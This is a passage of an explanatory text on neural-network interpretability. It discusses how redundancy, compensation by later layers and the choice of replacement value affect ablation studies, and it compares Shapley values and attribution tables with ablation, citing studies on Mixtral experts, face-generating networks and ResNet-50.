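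The opposite can happen when two units carry copies of a signal and the output is 1 if either fires. Removing either unit alone changes nothing, but removing both changes the output by 1. Lange and colleagues found that dropout encourages this redundancy. It made the groups much clearer because units within a group became near-copies of each other, although they had expected it to spread functions over many units and blur the groups. A very clear activation block can therefore consist of redundant units.

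Co-clustering tends to put copies of a unit in the same block because their rows are alike, which helps when we remove whole blocks. But a copy in another layer, or one the algorithm assigned to another group, can still keep the network working. One way to look for these copies is to remove the block along with the outside units that correlate with it most.

*Shapley values* give each unit one score that takes account of these combinations. Let $V(S)$ be the network's performance when only the units in $S$ are on. Starting with every unit off, we switch them on in some order and record how much each one adds when its turn comes. The Shapley value is the average over all orders:

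$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \left[ V(S_i(R) \cup \{i\}) - V(S_i(R)) \right]$$

where $S_i(R)$ contains the units that come before unit $i$ in order $R$. For the two copies, whichever comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets 0.5. For the three taxi units, the values are 2, −2 and 0.

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) estimated these values for several networks, including Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight "experts", separate subnetworks that a router selects for each token. They tested the model on arithmetic, language identification and questions about capital cities. In one layer, removing one expert cut average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven made no significant difference.

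They then tested the model on school maths problems that they had not used to compute the values, and it solved about 65% of them. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy by only 14%, about as much as removing one high-contributing expert. Removing the 40 that contributed most lowered it to zero. The values thus predicted which experts mattered on new problems, but they ranked experts individually, so the removals did not test whether any of them form groups.

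They also tested groups in a network that generates pictures of faces. They clustered its filters by their contributions to the picture and removed whole clusters. Removing one cluster turned brown hair blond, and removing another turned open smiles into closed ones. Removing the clusters for both eyes and teeth left a dark patch around the eyes. These are examples, not success rates, but they show that removing clusters can either replace a feature with another or leave a gap. A test that only checked whether the faces still looked realistic would have missed the teeth cluster.

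The main drawback is that the calculation is slow. For Mixtral, it took almost nine days on one GPU with 1,000 random orders of 256 experts. It would take far longer for individual neurons, but we could treat whole blocks as the units. With 30 blocks and 1,000 orders, we would have to evaluate at most 30,000 versions of the network.

### Compensation by later layers

In the example with two copies, both were active from the start. With compensation, a later part of the network changes its behaviour in response to the ablation. Suppose a block adds 3 to the output, and a later unit adds 2 more than usual once the block is gone. Removing the block then lowers the output by only 1, although its direct contribution was 3.

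Liu and colleagues note earlier evidence that removing one attention head (one part of an attention layer) from a language model often makes others compensate. A small ablation effect can therefore mean either that the network didn't use the block or that other parts compensated for its removal.

Recording the later layers during the ablation helps tell these apart. If their activations change but the output stays the same, compensation is likely. In networks with skip connections, such as language models, we can also hold the later layers at their original activations and remove only the block's direct contribution to the output. In the example, this gives −3. A plain layered network has no direct contribution to remove, because the block affects the output only through the next layer.

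The direct effect measures what the block was doing in the intact network, while the total effect measures how well the network performs without it.

### Zero or average

So far, removing a unit has meant setting it to zero. The other common choice is to set it to its average activation. In the taxi example, suppose half the photographs show taxis, so the +2 unit's average activation is 0.5.

| Replacement for the +2 unit | Change in the output on taxis | Change on other photographs |
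|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Its average, 0.5 | −1 | +1 |

Setting a unit to its average adds a false half-strength signal on photographs where the unit was silent. In the protocol, this would make a unit with a specific effect seem to have a general one. Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 networks and found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages. False signals like these could plausibly explain the difference.

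Zero can be the worse replacement value for units that are always active. Suppose a brightness unit always stays between 78 and 82. Setting it to zero gives the next layer an input far outside the range it was trained on, so we would learn little from the damage about what the small variations do. Replacing the unit's value with 80 removes only those variations.

A third option is to copy the unit's activation from a random input outside the block, which avoids both problems for a single unit. For a whole block, we should copy all the activations from the same input, since mixing inputs could create combinations of activations that never occur. I would use zero for units that are usually silent and copied activations for the rest, and apply the same rule to the random groups. If a block's effect appears under only one kind of replacement, we should report that.

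### How far attribution tables help

We could avoid some of these problems by clustering contributions instead of activations. If we used conductance towards the taxi score, the three taxi units would have values of 2, −2 and 0 on taxis, so their rows would no longer look identical. If we then split the contributions by sign, the +2 and −2 units could go into separate groups, and the zero-weight unit would drop out.

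Melander and colleagues provide the best evidence that this works in a larger network. They recorded each channel's activation and its contribution to the top class score in a ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, then used sparse autoencoders to decompose the activations and contributions separately into patterns. For each of the 1,000 classes, they found the pattern that correlated most with the class, then removed that pattern's strongest channels or kept only those channels.

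Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on the class "black widow" and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognise black widows but little else. Across classes, patterns from contributions separated the target class from others better than patterns from activations did, and fewer channels had to be removed to eliminate the target class.

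The comparison between the two tables is fair because both kinds of pattern went through the same test. The result also suggests that the gap between response and effect is not limited to small digit networks. The method was less effective on a vision transformer, another kind of image network, though contributions still did better than activations there. The patterns used only positive contributions, so they would leave out the −2 unit, and all the contributions were to a single output.

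Even a signed attribution table can hide large effects that cancel. Liu and colleagues examined a unit in a small digit network that was very active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". They split its influence into the 16,384 paths that lead from it through two further layers of 128 units. Many paths were strong, but the positive and negative ones cancelled. The positive and negative totals were similar in size to those for "9" and "8", where the unit had large net effects. In an attribution table for "3", this unit would look like the zero-weight unit. They chose it partly because its activation and contribution did not match, so the example doesn't show how common such units are.

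Attribution also differs from ablation when units are redundant. Suppose two units each fire at 1, and the output is their sum, capped at 1. Conductance gives each unit 0.5, because both help raise the output until it reaches the cap. But removing either one leaves the output at 1. Conductance shares the credit reasonably, but it doesn't predict what the network will do without the unit. Attribution scores are still a good way to choose which blocks to ablate first, especially when there are too many to test.
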